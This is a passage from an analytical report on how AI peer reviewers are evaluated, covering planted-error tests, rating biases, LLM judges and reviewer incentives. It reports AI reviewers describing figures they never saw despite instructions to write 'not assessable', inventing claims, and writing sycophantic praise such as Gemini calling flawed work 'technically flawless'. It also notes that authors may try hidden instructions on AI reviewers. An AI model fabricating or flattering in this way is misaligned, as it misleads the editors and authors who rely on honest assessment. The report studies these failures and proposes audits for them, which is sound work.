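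Some false alarms come from misreading. In early tests of the AAAI-26 system, GPT-5 misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so Biswas and colleagues also gave it the plain-text version. This didn't fully solve the problem. In the survey after the conference, participants thought the AI reports were better than human ones at identifying technical errors in papers, but also somewhat more likely to contain technical errors themselves.

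AI reviewers can also invent things. King and Worthington, who favour using AI reviews, list made-up claims and sources among the common worries about them. Half of the reviews that Qwen and Pixtral wrote from text alone described figures the models had never received, although the review form told them to write "not assessable" in that case. Papers discuss their own figures, so a model can produce a plausible description from the surrounding text, and an area chair would have no reason to suspect that the reviewer hadn't seen them.

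Qwen and Pixtral found fewer errors with the figures than without them, and neither reliably caught an error by comparing the text with the image. Both gave higher scores when they had the figures, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 10 for Qwen and 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral. A conference that switched from text to full PDFs might therefore get more generous but less careful reviews.

Invented references seem easier to prevent. Biswas and colleagues ran an automatic tool on 1,356 citations in 100 of the AAAI-26 reports, then checked the ten flagged citations by hand. They found one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue. The system's web search presumably helped. But the check established only that the cited papers existed, not that the AI reviewer described them accurately. A report that cited a real but unrelated paper as proof that an idea was old would still have passed.

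Preventing false alarms can also lower the detection rate. The AAAI-26 system checks its own drafts, which may be one reason some of the significance errors it found never reached the authors. An auditor comparing two versions of a system therefore needs both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, since detection could rise only because the newer version keeps more of its doubtful objections.

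### How far to trust the test

In the AAAI-26 test, GPT-5.4 wrote the errors, GPT-5 looked for them and a model judged whether GPT-5 had found them. The judging seems sound, since two people who checked 40 of the verdicts agreed that 39 were correct. The choice of errors is more worrying, because if models from the same company tend to overlook the same kinds of error, GPT-5.4 would rarely plant the ones GPT-5 misses, and the detection rate would be too high.

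Many of the errors were also too trivial to matter. The two people who checked the sample of 35 agreed that 22 were worth raising in a review and that nine were too minor, and disagreed about the other four. If the sample is typical, a reviewer who reported every error worth raising and ignored the rest would have a detection rate of about 63%, almost exactly what the AAAI-26 system achieved. Nobody has shown that the errors the system missed were the trivial ones. But detection was lowest for presentation and significance, the two categories with the most doubtful errors, so some of its apparent failures may have been good judgement.

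*FLAWS* is stronger on this point. People checked 59 errors generated by each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be real scientific errors. It also used papers first posted after January 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of four of the five models. Some of the AAAI-25 papers may have been online before GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, and a model trained on the original version of a paper could detect that a passage has changed without identifying why it is wrong.

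Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, even when the model has never seen the paper. An auditor who changes a sentence usually leaves the rest of the paper as it was, so the error clashes with its surroundings. But an author who makes a mistake believes it and builds the rest of the paper around it, so the method, results and conclusion may agree with one another and all be wrong. Human reviewers do badly with natural faults. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials, although missing details are a different kind of fault from the errors that Schroter planted.

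Researchers have tried using natural errors instead, mostly from papers that their authors later withdrew. Xi and colleagues point out that withdrawal notes are often too vague to identify the error, and that these papers may contain other errors. Identifying the errors by hand works better but is slow. One team collected 91 errors from 83 papers.

Finding an error is different from judging how much it matters. A report gets full credit on a planted-error test even if it lists a fatal flaw nineteenth, among minor complaints. A reviewer could find every error and still recommend acceptance. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but argues that Brian's trial has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where much of the work is deciding which problems are important. An auditor could partly test this judgment by checking whether the score falls when the planted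 error is serious and stays the same when it is trivial. *PaperAudit-Bench* is somewhat encouraging, since AI reviewers that explicitly searched for errors became more critical and better at telling papers apart.

The best argument for planting errors in papers is that the auditor knows the right answer before the review begins, which isn't the case when comparing reviews with human scores, acceptance decisions or citations. A reviewer who misses a trial's faulty randomisation is wrong, even if many others missed it too. Shah argues that error detection should be a core part of evaluating AI reviewers.

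Low detection rates are more informative than high ones, provided that the errors are real and worth reporting. If a model misses a reversed trend that a table in the same paper contradicts, it is unlikely to do better on errors that nothing in the paper contradicts. A model that finds 96% of planted errors still needs to be tested on natural ones, such as mistakes that readers found in papers after a conference had accepted them.

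## Judging the quality of a review

When researchers plant errors in a paper, they know what a reviewer should find. Much of a review has no known answer to check against, such as whether a suggested experiment is worth running or a complaint about novelty is fair. To judge whole reviews, researchers usually have people, or increasingly a language model, read and rate them.

Such ratings can mix up three different qualities. A review is correct if its claims about the paper are true. It is useful if it helps an area chair reach a better decision or helps the authors improve the paper. It is liked if readers rate it highly. A list of typos may be correct but hardly useful. A criticism that rests on a misunderstood proof is incorrect, but it may still be useful if it leads the authors to explain the proof better. Authors may like a warm, vague report that suggests no changes.

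*Development of ARCADIA*, which describes a tool for rating reviews in medicine, defines quality as usefulness to editors and authors. This is probably what most journals want, but it is hard to measure because one would have to know what the editor would have decided, and what the authors would have changed, without the report. Most studies of AI reviews instead measure whether the reviews are correct or whether people like them.

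### The Review Quality Instrument

Medical journals have a standard questionnaire for rating reviews, the Review Quality Instrument, which van Rooyen, Black and Godlee published in 1999. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) reproduces its questions. A rater gives 1 to 5 points for how fully the reviewer discussed the importance of the research question, the paper's originality, its methods, its writing and presentation, and the authors' interpretation of their results. The rater also scores how constructive the comments are and how well examples from the paper support them. An eighth question, on tone, runs from "abusive" to "courteous". According to *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, later versions dropped the question on tone, and the overall score is the average of the other seven.

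The instrument's main weakness is that it records whether a reviewer discussed a topic, not whether the reviewer was right, as *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* points out. A reviewer who wrongly argued at length that the randomisation had failed could get top marks for methods. The scale also rewards length, since the highest marks on several questions are for "extensive" discussion.

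Kowalczuk and colleagues had two senior editorial staff rate 800 reports from three biomedical journals. The two raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of around 0.4 on most questions. Author-suggested reviewers scored about as well as other reviewers but were much more likely to recommend acceptance. At two of the journals, each manuscript had one reviewer of each kind, so differences between manuscripts cannot explain this. Two reports can therefore get the same quality score and recommend opposite decisions, so an editor can't use the score to choose between them.

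In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab and colleagues used the instrument to compare five language models with human reviewers at *The BMJ*. In their preliminary results, one experienced editor rated 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of the same five submissions. The AI reviews averaged higher than the human ones for discussing the methods' strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70), commenting on writing and presentation (3.72 against 1.80), and constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). These gaps are large, but they rest on five papers and one editor's opinion. The instrument also mostly measures whether a review covers a list of topics, which language models do readily. Alahdab and colleagues planned to extend the study to 200 submissions and add a second editor.

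### Padded reviews at NeurIPS 2022

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, studied how trustworthy such ratings are. They recruited 7,740 authors, reviewers and area chairs from NeurIPS 2022, who rated 9,870 of the conference's reviews from 1 to 7. Raters also judged, on five-point scales, whether each review showed an understanding of the paper, covered what it should, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback.

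The study included a randomised trial of review length. Goldberg and colleagues took ten reviews, each of a different paper, and wrote a longer version of each without adding anything of substance. They repeated the summary in later sections, copied in the paper's abstract, turned headings into introductory sentences and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. Then 458 reviewers and area chairs who had not handled these papers each rated one review, in either its original or padded form. They did not know the trial was about length.

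The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. If one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version had a 64% chance of scoring higher, counting ties as half. If padding had no effect, the chance would be 50%. Padding raised the ratings for coverage most, by 0.83 points, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. It also raised the ratings for constructiveness, support and understanding.

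The raters were volunteers and no decision depended on their ratings, so they may have read less carefully than an area chair would. The trial also doesn't show that long reviews are bad, since a thorough reviewer usually has more to write. But if length alone raises ratings, they will tend to favour long reviews over short ones even when the long ones add no substance.

Raters also disagreed about reviews roughly as often as reviewers disagree about papers. When two people had rated the same two reviews and each preferred one over the other, they disagreed about which was better 28 to 32% of the time, depending on the question. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed about papers 25 to 30% of the time. Random ratings would produce disagreement 50% of the time.

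Goldberg and colleagues also split the variation in ratings into the three parts that Cortes and Lawrence had used for paper scores. For every unit of variation from real differences between reviews, area chairs' strictness added 0.46 and a remainder added 1.47. Real differences between reviews therefore account for 1 / (1 + 0.46 + 1.47), or 34%, of the variation in ratings, compared with about 45% for papers at NeurIPS 2014. A study would need about eight raters per review for real differences to account for 80% of the variation in average ratings.

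The ratings do give some information about a review's quality, however. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which reviewers read an invented manuscript with known flaws, and editors tended to give higher ratings to the reviews that reported more of the flaws.

Authors were also biased towards reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They kept only pairs of similar length that other raters had scored within a point of each other. Authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. This comparison was not an experiment, and authors know their own papers best. They may have noticed misreadings that the other raters missed, and a reviewer who misreads a paper may well recommend rejecting it. But such misreadings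 would have to be very common to explain a gap two and a half times as large as the effect of padding.

### Long and generous AI reviews

AI reviews could benefit from both biases. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. For *Nature Communications*, the averages were 1,306 and 550. The padded reviews at NeurIPS were only about three times as long as the originals, so we can't tell from Goldberg's trial how much a sevenfold difference would add to ratings.

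Much of that extra length had substance. GPT-5's ICLR reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in the human reviews. A single GPT-5 review covered 52% of the weaknesses that a paper's human reviewers raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those the other human reviewers raised. But when Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 did about as well as a person, so it covered more because it raised more concerns, and there is little sign that it chose them better.

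GPT-5 was also generous, giving an average score of 6.8 to papers that human reviewers scored at 4.3, so an author comparing the two would often be comparing a favourable review with an unfavourable one. Goldberg and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which authors found GPT-4's reviews more helpful than some human ones. They warn that authors' preference for praise, and any padding in the model's reviews, could have produced a false result.

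### How readers have rated AI reviews

Researchers have asked authors, committee members, scientists and editors to compare AI and human reviews. Two such studies are *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) and *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The table shows them alongside three studies cited in earlier sections.

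| Study | Who judged | Did they know which reviews were AI-written? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Authors and committee members at AAAI-26 (5,834 responses) | Yes | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
| Lemberger and colleagues | 109 authors | Yes | People ahead on five of seven, about level on two |
| Kim and colleagues | 45 scientists | Probably, from the layout | One model ahead of the best human reviewer, two level |
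| Zancanaro and colleagues | Two journal editors | No, unless they guessed | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |
| King and Worthington | GPT-5.5, and three former editors for ten pairs | No, unless they guessed | AI ahead in nearly every comparison |

The AAAI-26 survey had respondents rate statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews outscored human reviews most on finding technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They also scored higher on suggestions about research design (0.49) and on thoroughness (0.48). But respondents also found them more likely than human reviews to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

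Everyone could see which report was the AI's, and people chose whether to respond, so enthusiasts and opponents may both have been overrepresented. The AI reports also carried no score or recommendation, whereas many human reports presumably recommended rejection. If AAAI authors are like those at NeurIPS, they rated those human reports lower for recommending rejection. This may be one reason authors favoured the AI reports more strongly than committee members did. It probably isn't the only reason, because authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reports more thorough.

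The mix of respondents also differed. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review half a point lower than committee members did, that difference alone would give the AI reviews a lead of about 0.18 points. This is too small to explain their largest leads, but it could make their disadvantages look smaller than they are.

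About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI report they rated had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, but if that figure is even roughly right, most committee members can't have found the reports very useful for reaching a decision.

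Lemberger and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from authors. They contacted 408 researchers whose papers had gone through Review Commons, a service that reviews papers without accepting or rejecting them. Each author compared its human reviews with one from qed, an AI tool. On scales from 0 to 5, authors rated the human reviews as more critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based. They rated the AI and human reviews as about equally clear and polite.

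The comparison put the AI at a disadvantage, because authors compared its single review with the combined reports of typically three people. They also knew which review was the AI's, and may have been prejudiced for or against it. But two of the three researchers had founded qed and the third managed Review Commons, so they had little reason to design a study that qed would lose. Since Review Commons doesn't accept or reject papers, resentment at rejection should have mattered less than at AAAI, which may partly explain why human reviews did better.

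Authors in the same survey could vote for up to three uses of AI review. The most popular was checking their own papers before submission. Few voted for a journal that relied mainly on AI reviews, even with an editor overseeing them. An author may therefore like AI feedback without wanting an AI reviewer to help decide on a paper.

### Judging one criticism at a time

Kim and colleagues had experts judge each criticism separately, which avoided some problems with overall ratings, such as rewarding a review for its length or a mistaken criticism for being well written. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of the 82 *Nature*-family papers, each working on papers in their own subfield. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence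 for it.

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of the three criteria, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated human, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human on every criterion. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The top-rated human is a demanding comparison because the ratings are noisy, so the highest rating probably reflects luck as well as skill.

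However, Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and set no limit for the human reviewers. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human ones 8.8. The limit gave the AI reviewers good reason to leave out typos. If the top-rated human reviews were of ordinary length, they would have contained three or four criticisms that passed all the tests, and GPT-5.2's reviews two or three. The team also compared whole reviews, and reports on the website of the CMU Paper Reviewer, a tool from the same project, that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers. Its lead therefore depends partly on counting criticisms one by one.

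The scientists could probably tell which criticisms came from a model, because each AI criticism had a headed claim followed by quotations and comments, whereas human reviewers mostly wrote ordinary paragraphs. The AI layout may also have helped the AI reviewers on the evidence question, though quotations do make a criticism easier to check.

The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. Three of these accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements, and treated minor issues as serious.

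Zancanaro and colleagues did the most to hide where reviews came from. They collected 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal and generated 41 more with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators then rewrote all 118 in a common format, removing bullet points and stock openings that might identify a review as AI-written. Two editors who didn't know the sources scored each review out of 14. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues acknowledge that the editors may still have recognised some AI reviews. The investigators also knew the sources while rewriting, so they could have unintentionally improved one group more than the other.

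Some results favour human reviewers over AI. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, mentions a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

### A language model as the judge

King and Worthington make the strongest claim for AI reviews, and most of their evidence comes from a language model's judgements. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to help academics improve papers before submitting them to a journal. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

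The study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript under two conditions. In one, it had only the manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its reviewers. In the other, it had a custom prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with a human review of the same manuscript, overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It compared each pair twice, reversing their order the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. If GPT-5.5 had chosen at random, each side would have won 25% of the pairs, with the rest undecided.

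King and Worthington report that AI reviews won 87 to 100% of the pairs, depending on the area. They also report that the rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of that in the human reviews, and that the AI reviews contained no invented sources.

One language model may favor another's review for reasons unrelated to its quality. To guard against this, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company than the reviewer, and they repeated the test after rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. These precautions deal with wording better than with substance. Li objects that AIs think alike, and models from different companies do share many of their errors. If Claude and GPT both give more weight to a missing robustness check than to a weak theory, GPT would prefer Claude's review however it was worded, even if specialists in the field disagreed.

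A judge also needs to know whether the criticisms are true. GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the two reviews alone, so it could compare how convincing they were but could not check them against the paper. Dolan reports that King and Worthington later gave it the manuscripts as well, and that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs and never consistently preferred the human one. This is a better test, but its value depends on how well GPT-5.5 understands the papers. If it misses a subtle flaw in a proof, it may conclude that the human reviewer who found it was mistaken.

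*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports further complaints from social media that almost all the papers were quantitative and that a language model had drawn up the areas of comparison. King and Worthington, however, describe a wider range of papers, including purely qualitative ones. If a model did draw up the areas, the comparison may have favoured the kinds of comment that models make most readily.

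Three former journal editors checked the AI judge by comparing ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing which were AI-written. They too preferred the AI review in a large majority of their 30 judgements. Li replies that the editors would not have read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer does, so they could not really assess a review's scientific depth. Ten papers is also a small sample. Even if the AI review had won on all ten, its true win rate could plausibly be as low as 70%.

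King and Worthington still have a good case. They compared the AI reviews with unusually careful human ones, and bias in the judge would have to be extreme to produce results this lopsided. Zancanaro's editors and Kim's scientists also favoured AI reviews, though by smaller margins. The best AI reviews are probably now at least as good as most human ones by the standards readers use to judge a review. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether following the reviews improved authors' papers, so their result doesn't establish that the AI reviews were more useful.

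Before using a model to judge reviews, an auditor could test it the way Goldberg and colleagues tested people. The auditor could pad some reviews and, in others, replace a true criticism with an equally fluent false one. A model that rated reviews higher when they were padded, or failed to detect the false criticisms, would be unfit to compare AI reviewers.

### When authors have to answer

In all of these studies, the people or models that read AI reviews did not have to act on them. Li argues that this leaves out what matters most to authors at journals, the duty to answer every comment, and that no study has tested AI reviews with readers who have that duty.

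Adding an AI review could give authors considerably more work. Going by the medians that Fichtl and colleagues found at ICLR, three human reviews would contain about 33 concerns in total, and a single GPT-5 review would add another 36. Many would overlap, but authors would still have to work out which ones. Fichtl and colleagues also found that AI reviews more often asked for new experiments or analyses, while human reviewers more often asked for clarifications or changes to the text, which usually take less time.

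Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally rate AI reviews below human ones. That fits the results from Lemberger and colleagues but not the AAAI-26 survey, in which authors favoured the AI on most criteria. Li is probably right that the AI would have done worse at AAAI if authors had been required to respond to it. Li also concedes that authors may prefer whichever review gives them less to do, which is a reason not to rely on their opinion alone. A journal could settle the question by adding an AI review to a random half of its submissions, requiring authors to answer every point, and recording how long they took. Experts who didn't know which papers had received an AI review could then judge how much each paper had improved.

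In the NeurIPS 2026 experiment, reviewers work without a model, with free use of one, or with structured guidance. This is closer to real conditions because the reports count towards actual decisions. Area chairs rate the reports without knowing the condition, and they know the papers better than an outside rater would. Since NeurIPS assigns the condition separately for each paper, the researchers can also compare reports by the same person with and without help. NeurIPS's description of the design includes no results. Any results will concern AI-assisted reviews rather than fully AI-written ones, because a person remains responsible for every report.

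Even if area chairs aren't told who had help, they can see how long a report is. If reviewers write more with a model's help, area chairs may rate their reports higher for length alone, as they did with the padded reviews in 2022. Some reviewers in the unassisted group may also use a model, given how many ICML reviewers admitted to using one despite a ban. NeurIPS will log everything reviewers ask its official model, but it can't log their use of other models.

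## Incentives and accountability

Conferences hold a person responsible for each report partly because people take more care when they have something to lose, which an AI reviewer does not. How much this difference matters depends on whether human reviewers' incentives improve their reviews, and some incentives make reviews worse.

### What moves a human reviewer

Most reviewers work unpaid and fit reviewing around teaching and their own research. Bianchi, Grimaldo and colleagues (2018), in *The peer review game*, treat reviewing as a cooperation dilemma. Everybody gains from careful reviews, but a scientist who spends a day on someone else's paper has one less day for their own. With a deadline approaching, a reviewer can save time by skimming the proofs, and often nobody will notice.

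*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a survey of 307 reviewers for CHI, a large human-computer interaction conference. Their main reasons for reviewing were to encourage good research, give something back and find out about new work. Reviewers may also want a good reputation with the editors and area chairs who see their names, and ICML gives its top reviewers an award and free registration.

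Reviewers may also have motives unrelated to the paper's merits. The authors may be rivals for jobs and grants, people to whom the reviewer owes a favour, or powerful people who could retaliate if they guessed who wrote a harsh report.

### Signing reports

If reputation makes reviewers careful, they should write better reports when they have to sign them. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) tested this on 125 manuscripts at *The BMJ*. Each manuscript went to two reviewers, and the researchers asked one, chosen at random, to reveal their name to the authors. Two editors who did not know which reviewer had been asked then rated both reports with the Review Quality Instrument.

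Named reviewers scored 3.09 out of 5 on average and anonymous ones 3.06, and both groups took about the same time. Named reviewers recommended publication slightly more often (56% against 51%), but that difference could be chance. The clearest effect was on willingness to review. Of those asked to give their names, 35% declined, compared with 23% of the others.

The researchers replaced anyone who declined, so the named group contained only people willing to sign. If careless reviewers are the most likely to refuse, replacing them should have made signing look more effective than it is, yet the signed reports were no better than the unsigned ones. In Godlee's earlier trial, reviewers who had to sign found no more of the planted errors than those who did not.

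*The BMJ* later told some reviewers that their signed reports might appear on its website. According to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), this had no important effect on quality either, though it may have discouraged some people from reviewing and made the rest take longer.

Kowalczuk and colleagues report that in a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, signed reports scored 5.5% higher than unsigned ones. This small benefit is compatible with the first *BMJ* trial. A gain of 5.5% on an average of 3.06 is about 0.17 points, and the *BMJ* trial's margin of error allows for an advantage of up to 0.19.

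*The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of the research, concludes that signing reports has neutral to positive effects on their quality. Some of the positive evidence is weak, however. Signed reports at the publisher MDPI were 15% longer, but reviewers there choose whether to sign, and those who worked hard on a report may be more willing to sign it.

### Paying reviewers

Paying reviewers seems to make them more likely to finish reviews without making the reviews better. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports a trial at *Critical Care Medicine* from September 2023 to March 2024. The journal offered reviewers $250 for a completed report in alternate two-week periods.

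*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) found that offering reviewers payment raised the share of invitations that led to a finished report from 42% to 50%. Paid reports also arrived about a day sooner. Editors gave both paid and unpaid reports a median quality score of 75 out of 100, but they rated only 205 of the 333 reports.

The journal got poor value from these payments. It offered money for 206 completed reports, but at the unpaid rate it would have received about 175 anyway, so each additional report cost around $1,600. In an earlier trial at an economics journal, a $100 gift card had more effect on speed, cutting the median review time by eight days.

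Specific feedback may improve reviews more than money or publicity. At ICLR 2025, an AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reports and privately suggested changes to vague or unprofessional comments. The Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research, describes the results on its development blog. About 27% of reviewers who received suggestions revised their reports, with no prospect of reward or punishment. People comparing the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The revised reports were also longer, which probably helped, because padding reviews raised their ratings at NeurIPS 2022.

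### Rivalry

A reviewer who competes with an author has a reason to mark the author down. This is hard to show with real papers, because a rival's low score may be honest. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) therefore studied it in a laboratory in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*.

The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* describes an experiment in which 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. Each participant also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display. In one version of the experiment, each displayed picture earned its creator a fixed amount. In the competitive version, the successful creators shared the reward, so a reviewer lost money when a rival's picture got in.

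Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative but the reviews less fair. Many reviewers deliberately gave low scores to pictures competing for the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers agreed less with one another. Balietti and colleagues also collected 23,627 ratings from people outside the game. By those ratings, the stricter selection under competition did not raise the average quality of the displayed pictures, because reviewers rejected more of the good ones too.

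Reviewers at a large conference have much less to gain from getting a good paper rejected. ICML 2026 accepted 6,552 of its 24,661 submissions. Even if the number of places were fixed, rejecting one good paper would open only one place for about 18,000 other rejected papers. The temptation is much stronger when the reviewer and the author are racing to publish the same idea, since the first to publish gets most of the credit.

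An AI reviewer has no paper of its own competing with the ones it reviews. If rivalry causes some of the disagreement between human reviewers, AI reviewers should be free of that part, though their operators may not be neutral. A company whose model reviews papers about its competitors' models has the same motive as a rival reviewer. An auditor could test for this bias by changing the model names in a paper and checking whether the review changes.

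### Favours and threats

Michael Littman, a computer scientist who has helped organise several large conferences, described in Communications of the ACM in 2021 how reviewers cheat together in collusion rings. Members tell each other the titles of their submissions, hide their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's papers. They then write glowing reports, and may privately lobby the area chair.

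The conferences Littman describes accept 15 to 25% of papers and meet once a year, and some countries tie researchers' promotions and salaries to how many papers they get accepted there. These stakes explain why people risk colluding. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reports that three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of collusion. Littman withheld the details of the main case, so outsiders cannot judge how many papers it affected.

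Reviewers can trade favours without arranging to. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* reports on a game in which members of six research laboratories solved problems and reviewed each other's solutions. In the three laboratories with open reviewing, each solution a player accepted raised the chance that others would accept the player's own next one by about 2%, but there was no such effect when reviewing was closed. The effect under open reviewing was only just statistically significant, but it is what we would expect if people remember who was kind to them.

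Littman adds that colluders sometimes send threatening messages to honest reviewers whose names they discover. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the website that runs ICLR's reviewing, exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and ICLR learned that data on 10,000 submissions were circulating. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately, and reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. As ICLR explains in its retrospective, the organisers restored every score to what it was before the authors replied, stopped the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair. They also banned the offenders who belonged to the ICLR community, although many of the reported cases came from outside it.

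Naming reviewers lets authors hold them to account but also take revenge, a risk that the *BMJ* trials could not fully measure. Nobody can threaten or bribe an AI reviewer, though authors can still try to influence one with flattering rewrites or hidden instructions.

### What accountability consists of

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. In peer review, this requires an identifiable person, a duty to explain the report and a possible sanction if the report is bad.

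An anonymous conference reviewer has some incentives and some accountability. The area chair knows who the reviewer is, and the authors can challenge the report without knowing who wrote it. Reviewers can be sanctioned, but one who misses a fatal error will rarely hear about it.

Someone might use this definition to argue against AI reviewers:

1. Sanctions keep reviewers careful.
2. An AI reviewer cannot be sanctioned.
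3. So its reports are less trustworthy than a person's.

Little direct evidence supports the first premise. The trials above tested publicity and money, not punishment for careless work. Rules can influence reviewers. In the ICML 2026 survey, 62% of the reviewers who explained why they had not used a language model said they were following the policy. But obeying a ban is easier than checking a proof properly, and a sanction can only help with faults caused by lack of effort. In the experiment Shah described, 78 of 79 reviews missed the planted error, and some of those reviewers may have tried hard to check the paper.

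Anonymous reviewers are also a problem for the premise that sanctions make reports trustworthy. Conference reviewers have faced few sanctions, so if the premise were true, most of their reports would not deserve much trust.

Sanctions deter people from doing bad work and remove those who do it anyway. Deterrence makes no sense for a model, which has no career to damage and no papers for a conference to reject. Removal works well, because a conference can correct the prompt or withdraw the model, and the change applies to every later report. Excluding one careless person improves only the few reports that person would have written.

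The people who run the model can also be held accountable for it. At AAAI-26, an identifiable team built the system and published an evaluation of it. A conference that uses a bad AI reviewer can lose its reputation, and the company that supplied the model can lose a customer. However, responsibility is harder to assign when one group trains the model, another writes the prompt and a third relies on the report. An operator also tends to answer for the system's average performance, but an author whose paper was rejected over a misread table wants that error explained, and nobody on a team responsible for 22,977 reports has read them all.

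The threat of sanctions is only one reason to trust something. People trust a thermometer because someone has checked it against known temperatures, and they could trust an AI reviewer for the same reason if it passed tests with known answers. Those tests would not give a wronged author anyone to complain to, so a conference needs an accountable person even if its AI reviewer makes fewer mistakes than people do.

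### A habit of pleasing

Training can give an AI reviewer habits with effects similar to those of human motives, even though it doesn't have those motives. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. People often like agreement and praise, so a model may learn to flatter, a habit researchers call sycophancy.

Bianchi and colleagues, the organisers of Agents4Science, found examples of excessive praise in their AI reviews, especially those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One Gemini review called a paper "technically flawless" and "rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful", although the human expert found the experiments incomplete. A person might write such a review to help a friend, but that motive can't explain Gemini's review.

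At a conference, a reviewer returning a favour helps one author at the expense of others, while a model that praises everybody leaves the ranking much as it was but gives the area chair no warning about the weak papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found a similar combination of inflated scores and missed errors.

High scores alone don't prove that a model is sycophantic, because it may have missed the paper's flaws. An auditor could distinguish the two by submitting the same paper several times and changing only who seems to be asking for the review, such as its author, an editor or a rival. The scores should be similar if the model is only missing flaws, but highest for the author if it is sycophantic.

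Training does not have to make models flatter authors. GPT-5 had the same instructions as Gemini at Agents4Science but scored papers far lower. Companies can also train models to be more critical, and the newer Claude Opus in Guo's comparison accepted far fewer papers than the older one. A conference therefore cannot assume that the leniency or harshness it measured last year still persists.

### The ICML 2026 trial

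ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For 2026 it tried two policies at once. The conservative policy banned all use. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. ICML wanted to keep human assessment central while respecting authors who did not want their papers fed to a model. Under both policies, reviewers remained responsible for everything in their reports.

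For 29% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban, which meant they had to be willing to review under it themselves. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy, and the rest would accept either. This left enough papers and reviewers that could be assigned to either policy for a randomised trial, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes.

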